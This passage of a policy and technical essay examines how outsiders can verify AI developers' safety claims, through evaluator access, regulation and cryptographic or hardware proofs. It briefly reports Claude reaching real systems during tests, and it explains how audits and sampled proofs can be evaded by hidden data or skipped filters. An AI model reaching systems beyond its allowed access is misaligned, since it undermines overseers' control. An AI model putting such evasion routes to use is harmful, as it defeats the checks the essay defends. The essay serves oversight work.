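A developer normally decides which versions of a model an evaluator gets. If the helpful-only version still refuses some questions, the evaluator may wrongly conclude that it doesn't know the answers. Anthropic's own tests had this problem on a small fraction of biology tasks. A dishonest developer could also hand over a weaker model and call it helpful-only. An evaluator can reduce both risks by briefly retraining the model or checking that it performs well on related harmless tasks.

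Tests before a release are also hurried. In June, METR chose its 38 tasks to get a quick upper bound on Mythos 5, but afterwards wrote that it would need more hard tasks to establish that bound. An evaluator with a week to test four versions may have to choose between asking many questions and searching for better ways to ask them.

The tested version may also differ from the one people use. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI says developers' published evaluations may not represent how models are used inside the companies, where safeguards are often off. An audit of the full product would then provide little evidence about internal use, because the company's own staff and agents may use something closer to the post-trained model without filters.

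Even an accurate result can quickly become outdated. Anthropic changed Fable 5's classifier less than a month after release, which would have made any earlier score for the full product out of date, though scores for the base and helpful-only models would still have held. A classifier can also have an unintended gap. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post with the same name as Anthropic's report, highlights the company's disclosure that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks. An evaluator with a few days of access could easily have missed it too.

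#### Redactions and dependence

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October review of misalignment or redact any part of it, but did neither. Under the newer terms it has no veto (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can still require some redactions.

In November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had kept the right to say that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than silent deletion, but readers still can't check the reasoning, and METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

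Evaluators also depend on companies for access, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) complains that AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests that companies run or on assessors they select. Government institutes also run tests, so "entirely" slightly overstates the problem, but those institutes mostly need the companies' cooperation too. *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (Bogen, 2025) describes the general trade-off, in which assessors close to a company get better access but are less credible than hostile outsiders.

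METR's record suggests that depending on companies for access hasn't stopped it from criticising them. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it expected the company to revise the public version. This is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that a company METR criticises will invite it back or that the next evaluator will be as frank.

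### The developers' case for secrecy

Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show the evidence to evaluators and let them publish their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues, who want much stricter audits, agree that many details should stay confidential.

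The companies also want a say in when outside testing makes sense. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), recommends third-party assessments "in appropriate contexts", as a supplement to internal teams. It describes companies assessing a model's abilities first, then the measures that limit them. This is close to comparing a helpful-only model with a finished product, so a layer-removal audit wouldn't be completely new to companies.

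A strong reason to protect the helpful-only model itself is that a stolen copy would answer harmful requests without further work. The UK institute's nine bad runs also show that testing a model without its filters can harm bystanders. Both risks are reasons to use secure on-site access, in which evaluators work on the company's machines and leave without a copy. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or having an AI system summarise it.

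The case for hiding the results is weaker. Publishing the scores for the red dye would greatly help customers decide whether to rely on the product. It would also show thieves that the weights were worth stealing, which is a real risk, but the scores would add little to what Anthropic has already announced, which is that Fable 5 shares its weights with Mythos 5 and that filters account for much of the difference.

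Anthropic gives a different reason for November's redactions, saying they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is reasonable for a document about how to speed up AI research, but it would be a poor reason to withhold a filter's error rate.

Preparing for outside scrutiny can also improve a company's own evidence. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached real systems during tests, and found three. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it came across a set that the search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found before METR had examined anything. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

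### Who could require an audit?

All the access described so far was voluntary. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for how far a reader can rely on an audit. In January they put the best current practice at the first level, where auditors depend heavily on information from the company. At the second, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors use more private information and examine the company as a whole. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. METR's access since October looks closer to the second level than the first, at least for the subjects it covers.

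They also want every finding to list the conditions under which it remains valid, so that it lapses when those conditions change. This would suit a layer-removal audit well, because a new classifier would invalidate the full product's score but not the other scores.

#### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...", August 2026). The AI Act lets the Commission request access through an API or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It also requires providers to document where their training data came from and how they cleaned and filtered it, and the Commission can fine them for misleading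 answers.

On paper, this is the strongest power any regulator has over claims about pretraining. But a written account of a filter doesn't prove that it worked, and the Commission will need experts who know what to ask for. The European think tank interface has urged the EU and its members to fund outside assessors through grants and competitions, which would also make them less dependent on the companies. It is less clear how far the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The Next Web reported in "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports" (October 2026) that some lawyers think an exemption for research excludes the kind of testing in which the recent break-ins happened.

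#### California

California's SB 53 relies mostly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it, unless the company made the statement in good faith and had reasonable grounds. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

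The rule gives specific claims some legal force. If a company wrote that it had removed certain virology papers before pretraining and it hadn't, the state could take it to court. But a company that mentions only "several data cleaning and filtering methods" faces very little legal risk. The rule may even encourage companies to be vague, because vague statements are harder to disprove.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the law's approach of trusting companies to manage risks while letting government bodies check their claims. They call it a critical first step, but argue that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, or it will trust companies' claims much more than it verifies them. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, which shows how small the pool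 of experts is. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period before people move between companies and auditors.

#### Washington

Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 concerns AI models' cyber abilities. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), explains that agencies will measure models against a classified benchmark. The government will then ask participating developers for up to 30 days' access to models above a secret threshold before trusted partners receive them. FAS objects that the director of the National Security Agency both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside would catch an error. It recommends that federally funded research centres check the assessments, because these centres don't depend on developers for money.

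The benchmark could show that a model has a dangerous ability, but a low score would be hard to interpret. Unless the agencies can test the model with its filters off, they might mistake the effect of its safeguards for a lack of ability.

Three major proposals were pending in Congress on 4 December, according to Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies. OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act in September, according to Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026). The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards.

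| Arrangement | Pretraining data | Checkpoints and helpful-only versions | Deployment filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-level audits (Brundage and colleagues) | Yes, through access to training processes | Yes, through access to model internals | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Documents on sources and filtering | Not named, but the Commission could ask | Probably, as part of managing systemic risk |
| SB 53 | Only what the developer discloses | Only what the developer discloses | Only what the developer discloses |
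| EO 14409 | No | Models before release, for cyber tests | Not clearly |
| FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts | Depends on the regulator's tests | Depends on the regulator's tests | Probably, since the regulator would assess products |
| SAFE AI Act | Possibly, through evaluators inside the company | Possibly, by the same route | Probably |

### Audits that miss the point

Legally required audits can achieve very little. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important risks, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour. A similarly narrow audit of a chatbot might certify only that it refuses dangerous questions, a test that a model with superficial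 safeguards would easily pass.

Quality control of the evaluators themselves is another weakness. In a White House accord this year, AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would profit from stricter rules, but Brundage and colleagues similarly argue for an official body that could revoke bad auditors' accreditation.

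Cotra's more basic worry, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), is that companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or disprove. The science isn't ready for many questions about loss of control, but it is ready for much of what a layer-removal audit would measure. Whether a model can give a recipe with its classifiers off is a factual question, and a developer with a helpful-only model already has almost everything it needs to answer it. A regulator could start by requiring developers to report the scores for each version, a date, and the name of whoever chose the questions.

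## Cryptographic and hardware proof

Even if a developer published a score for every version of its model, customers would still have to trust that the version an evaluator tested in May is the one they are using in June. Cryptography and specialised hardware can replace some of this trust without requiring the developer to hand over its weights or data. These methods are most useful for checking claims about deployment and least developed for claims about pretraining, the stage developers also document most vaguely.

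### Commitments, proofs and attestation

A commitment is a short published string that identifies a file without revealing its contents. The developer computes the string with a hash function, which works on files of any size. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that produce the same string. A developer that publishes a commitment to its weights therefore can't later pass off other weights as the same model.

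For a large collection of documents, the developer can build a Merkle tree by hashing each document, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until a single hash is left. To prove that one document is among a million, the developer needs to reveal only about 20 hashes. A claim about filtering is harder to prove because the developer has to show that something is missing. It could prove that one exact file is absent, but that wouldn't rule out a copy with an extra comma, which has a different hash.

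A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a computation correctly without revealing its private inputs. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large grids of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where each grid has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Redoing this takes a billion small multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random column of numbers, *r*, and test whether

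*A* × (*B* × *r*) = *C* × *r*

which takes three million. If *C* is wrong anywhere, a random *r* will almost certainly expose the error. This simple version requires the checker to see the grids. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe how full proof systems use random challenges in a similar way on committed numbers, so that the checker learns only that the claim holds.

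Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which software and model it is running. The processor has a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. A secure chip hashes the software loaded there and signs the result with a key that nobody can extract. Anyone can check the signature but must trust the hardware's vendor.

### Pretraining: checking the transcript

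Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, designed a way to check which data produced a model. The developer gives a trusted verifier a training transcript, which contains the data, the code, the settings and the checkpoints. The check works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer hashes every document and combines the hashes with a random number to make a seed. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the documents.
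2. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints at regular intervals.
3. The verifier recomputes the seed from the data and confirms the starting weights and the order.
4. For each segment between two checkpoints, the verifier tests whether the model had just learned from the documents listed there.
5. The verifier looks for unusually large changes in the weights, retrains suspicious segments and compares the results with the reported checkpoints.

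The seed stops a developer from constructing an innocent-looking dataset afterwards. Changing one character in one document would change the order of the whole dataset, so it would no longer match the checkpoints.

Step 4 relies on a measure of memorisation:

memorisation = average prediction error on held-out documents − prediction error on this document

In the team's experiments, this number was highest at the checkpoint straight after the model saw a document, then gradually fell. The verifier needs to test only about 1% of the documents. This testing and the hashing together take about 1.3% as much computing as training, though retraining segments takes more. The team ran its main experiments on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights and also found the memorisation pattern in public models with up to a billion weights.

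#### Omitted and disguised data

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes an obvious way to cheat, in which a developer trains on a private dataset before training on the declared one. The seed makes this difficult, because the declared run has to start from random weights. Choi and colleagues also simulated a developer that joined two separate runs. The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the earlier documents.

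A developer that follows the declared procedure but adds a little undeclared text is much harder to catch. The memorisation test can't help, because the verifier doesn't know which documents to test. Retraining the affected segment reveals the addition, if the verifier can find that segment. In the GPT-2 experiment, adding 5% of extra text from another source to one segment caused a visible jump in the weights. A developer could hide the jump by leaving out some declared text at the same time, although the memorisation test might then catch the omission.

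The GPT-2 run had 18 segments. If one contained hidden text and nothing looked suspicious, a verifier who retrained three at random would have to repeat a sixth of the training run for a one in six chance of finding it.

How easily retraining exposes a false claim about a safety filter depends heavily on how much text the developer hid. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. If a developer falsely claimed to have used such a filter, nearly every segment would contain extra text, so retraining almost any of them should expose the claim as false. A few hundred virology papers slipped into one segment would probably go undetected, since Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions. They also found weaker memorisation near the end of training, when midtraining could let filtered material back in.

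A developer could commit to every document it used and still describe the collection falsely. A keyword search could miss the recipe for Orrel green if someone had translated it into French, or if an older model had written it into a story about a dyer, even though all the fingerprints matched. The verifier in this scheme can at least read the documents, but the developer then has to show somebody its data and weights, which is what many developers most want to avoid.

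#### A proposal for hiding the data

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a way to check pretraining without revealing the data. The developer would commit to the model's design, starting weights and dataset before training. During the run, the computers would publish hashes of their intermediate results, and an auditor's device would record hashes of the messages between machines. The auditor would choose some steps to check, and the developer would rerun them and prove in zero knowledge that the results matched. The same proofs could cover rules about the data, such as that every document must pass a stated filter.

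The team estimates that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model like the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1. An earlier estimate of the overhead for zero-knowledge proofs of training was about 500,000 times. The difference is mainly because the developer would prove only sampled steps. Nobody has built the system yet. The team lists 13 open problems and expects a deployable proof of concept to take about three years. The current design doesn't cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

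Developers could already publish a fingerprint of their training data before each run. This would cost very little and stop them from changing their account of the data later.

### Post-training: from one checkpoint to the next

A proof of post-training starts with two committed checkpoints and shows that a stated procedure turned one into the other. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the developer also commits to the training examples, then proves that each batch came from them and that each weight update followed the declared method.

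Proof of how a model was trained could settle some questions about where its safeguards sit. Suppose a base model gives the recipe for Orrel green and the released model refuses. If the developer proves that the only difference between the two is training on a committed set of refusals, the safeguard must sit in post-training. The proof would also rule out an undisclosed unlearning step. It would suit a claim like Moonshot's about Kimi K3.1 Pro, because the starting model's weights are public and anyone can compute their fingerprint.

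The largest demonstrations are still small. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers models with up to 13 billion weights. Xia and colleagues report that proving one training step on a data-centre GPU takes 122–249 seconds, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At the slower rate, proving 1,000 steps would take nearly three days on one GPU.

*VeriLoRA* also proves only low-rank fine-tuning, a light method that trains a small set of added numbers. Developers normally teach a model to refuse with heavier methods, including reinforcement learning. Choi and colleagues' transcript check doesn't work for reinforcement learning either, because the model generates much of the data during training, so the developer can't commit to it beforehand.

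Even a perfect proof that a developer followed a training procedure wouldn't show that the procedure worked. A developer could prove that it had trained a model on 10,000 refusals, and the model might still give dangerous instructions to anyone who asked.

### Deployment: proving what produced a reply

Proofs about deployment have improved quickly. In 2024, the zkLLM system took about 0.39 seconds per token to prove the computation of a model with 13 billion weights. *Sable* (Solberg, November 2026) reported about 0.023 seconds per token for Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model, on a newer GPU. Proving a 4,096-token request takes 92.5 seconds and costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices, and the proof covers the whole reply, including where it stops.

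The largest model demonstrated so far has 400.7 billion weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit to a model and prove that a response came from it. Solberg reports a speed of about 111 tokens per second on one H100 GPU for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. By default, each proof checks only one token of the reply, but an optional setting checks every token against a looser standard. Pogorelec reports an overhead of 70–95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

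FlashProve hides a model's weights, but Sable hides them only partially. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable currently suits open-weight models.

Both systems' proofs also cover a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary GPU arithmetic can give slightly different results from run to run. Sable's version outputs the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A provider would therefore have to serve the whole-number version for the proof to apply to the model customers use.

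#### Cheaper checks

A provider can avoid most of the proving work by committing to all its intermediate results and proving only a random sample. Baser and colleagues' TensorCommitments, which does this, adds 0.97% to the provider's time on a model with 13 billion weights, and the customer's check takes 12 milliseconds. It caught 96% of the attacks they tried. But the customer needs the published weights to recompute the sampled numbers, so the method doesn't suit closed models.

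*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a similar method in which the customer holds only a commitment to the weights. But each proof reveals the weights it uses, so a provider would still reveal parts of its model.

Sampling is good at catching a provider that swaps the whole model, because nearly every sampled number will be wrong. It is much worse at catching a small change. In one experiment, *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) divided a small model's computation into 47 pieces and always proved the first and last, plus five others chosen at random. This took 22% as long as a full proof, but a single altered piece in the middle would have gone undetected eight times out of nine.

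#### Hidden prompts

Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* uses the covert safeguard in Claude Fable 5 to argue that developers should take guarantees about the running service as seriously as their published rules for a model's behaviour. If Anthropic had weakened the model with steering vectors or light fine-tuning, a full proof that the committed weights produced a reply would have failed, because both methods change the computation. The proof could still have succeeded if Anthropic had altered a hidden prompt instead.

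*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) has the provider commit to its hidden prompts as well as its weights. It checks the arithmetic that GPUs actually use, within a tolerance, so providers wouldn't need a whole-number version of the model. However, its default settings tolerate errors in just under half of the computation, and a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds. The design also leaves out external classifiers, so a provider would have to commit to a filter separately.

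### Auditing a model without seeing it

The same tools can prove a test result. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a developer commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. Because the auditor chooses the text after the commitment, the developer can't adjust the model to suit the test. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the operations the team covered took 131 seconds for 512 tokens.

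An auditor could use this to show that a committed base model predicts virology papers badly. That would support a claim about pretraining but prove nothing about the data. It also wouldn't rule out suppression, since a developer could present an unlearned model as its base model.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses attestation instead. The developer may first compress its model inside the protected hardware, which signs a record linking the two versions. The developer then loads its encrypted model and the auditor loads an encrypted test, so neither sees the other's secrets. The hardware runs the test and signs the score together with fingerprints of the model and the test. Later, a customer can send a question to the same model in protected hardware and get a reply with a signature that links the reply to the audit.

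Developers could use this for the layer-removal audit in the previous section by producing one signed score for the model alone and another for the model with its filter. But the prototype was slow. It ran a compressed Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights at 1.84 tokens per second on ordinary processors, compared with 202 on an unprotected GPU. The team expected GPUs that support attestation to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

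| Source | What the method checks | Largest model shown (weights) | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Data used in pretraining | 124 million; 1 billion for the memorisation test alone | 1.3% of training, plus retraining |
| *VeriLoRA* | One step of low-rank fine-tuning | 13 billion | Up to 249 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | Score on the auditor's text | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens |
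| Anthropic | One token of a reply, by default | 400.7 billion | 70–95 times the ordinary computation |
| Solberg | A whole reply | 32 billion | 41–50 times the ordinary computation |
| Baser and colleagues | A sample of the computation | 14 billion | About 1% |
| Schnabl and colleagues | An audit in protected hardware | 8 billion | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on a GPU |

Attestation is more practical for a busy service because protected hardware runs the model normally and doesn't have to prove every multiplication. But Song points out that attestation depends on the vendor's keys and firmware, and researchers have repeatedly found attacks on protected hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on several vendors' hardware so that readers can choose which to trust. This gives thieves more places to attack, though, because breaking any one system could leak the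 weights.

#### Published software and replayable tests

Apple uses attestation for customers in Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from Apple devices on the company's servers. Apple publishes the software images for these servers, and a device sends data only to a server that attests to running a published image. Schnabl and colleagues compare their own design to it because outsiders can inspect the software environment in both. If Apple ran a filter in that software, researchers could look for it. However, Apple also designs the chips that sign the attestations, so the proof relies on hardware from the company being checked.

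Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, proposes something similar for the safety tests that developers report in system cards. Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, wants developers to take three steps:

1. Include a fingerprint in each deployed model's name.
2. Run the system card's tests in protected hardware that records every transcript.
3. Put the deployed system in escrow and release it on a schedule fixed in advance, for example once public models are stronger in every risky area.

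Outsiders could then replay the tests and see whether the developer had reported them honestly. With the weights, they could also retrain the model to find out whether an ability had been absent or only suppressed. The results might come years too late to protect anyone, but the prospect of these checks would give developers a reason to be truthful now.

Replaying a test exactly also requires a service that gives the same answer each time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that current services often don't, even when set to always choose the most probable token. Tang's plan therefore depends on deterministic software.

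### A committed model and filter

Suppose a developer promises the dyers of Orrel that its chatbot won't reveal their green recipe. It publishes fingerprints of its model *M* and its filter *F*, and commits to this rule:

- draft = *M*(question)
- score = *F*(question, draft)
- reply = the draft if the score is below 0.8, and a stock apology otherwise

With each reply, the developer sends a zero-knowledge proof that it followed the rule, and states whether the filter blocked the draft. An outsider could then verify that:

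- the committed model and filter handled that request;
- an apology came from the filter and not from refusal training, which a status code alone can't prove;
- the developer hadn't changed the filter or its threshold since publishing the fingerprints;
- an evaluator's test results apply to this reply, if the evaluator published the same fingerprints.

Proving every reply might take too much computation. If a proof takes 50 times as much computation as an answer, the developer could prove only one reply in 100, which would add an average of half an answer's computation per reply. An outsider would choose which replies to prove after the developer had committed to all of them. If the developer secretly skipped the filter on 5% of replies, the chance that 100 such checks would all miss the skipped replies is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

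These proofs don't show how well the filter works. A filter that blocked harmless text and let dangerous instructions through would still produce valid proofs. Someone still has to measure the filter's error rate, but the result stays valid as long as the fingerprint doesn't change.

The proofs also cover only the replies that come with them. The developer could run the same model without a filter for its own staff or for selected customers, who would have no reason to complain. Anthropic openly offers such an arrangement with Mythos. A regulator could require proofs from every public service, but those proofs couldn't rule out a private service without the filter.

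If the developer also claims to have removed the recipe before pretraining, it could publish a fingerprint of its training data and prove that a search for "Orrel green" finds nothing. The dyers still wouldn't know whether the data contains the recipe under another name. They would need someone they trust to read the documents, or at least to choose better searches.
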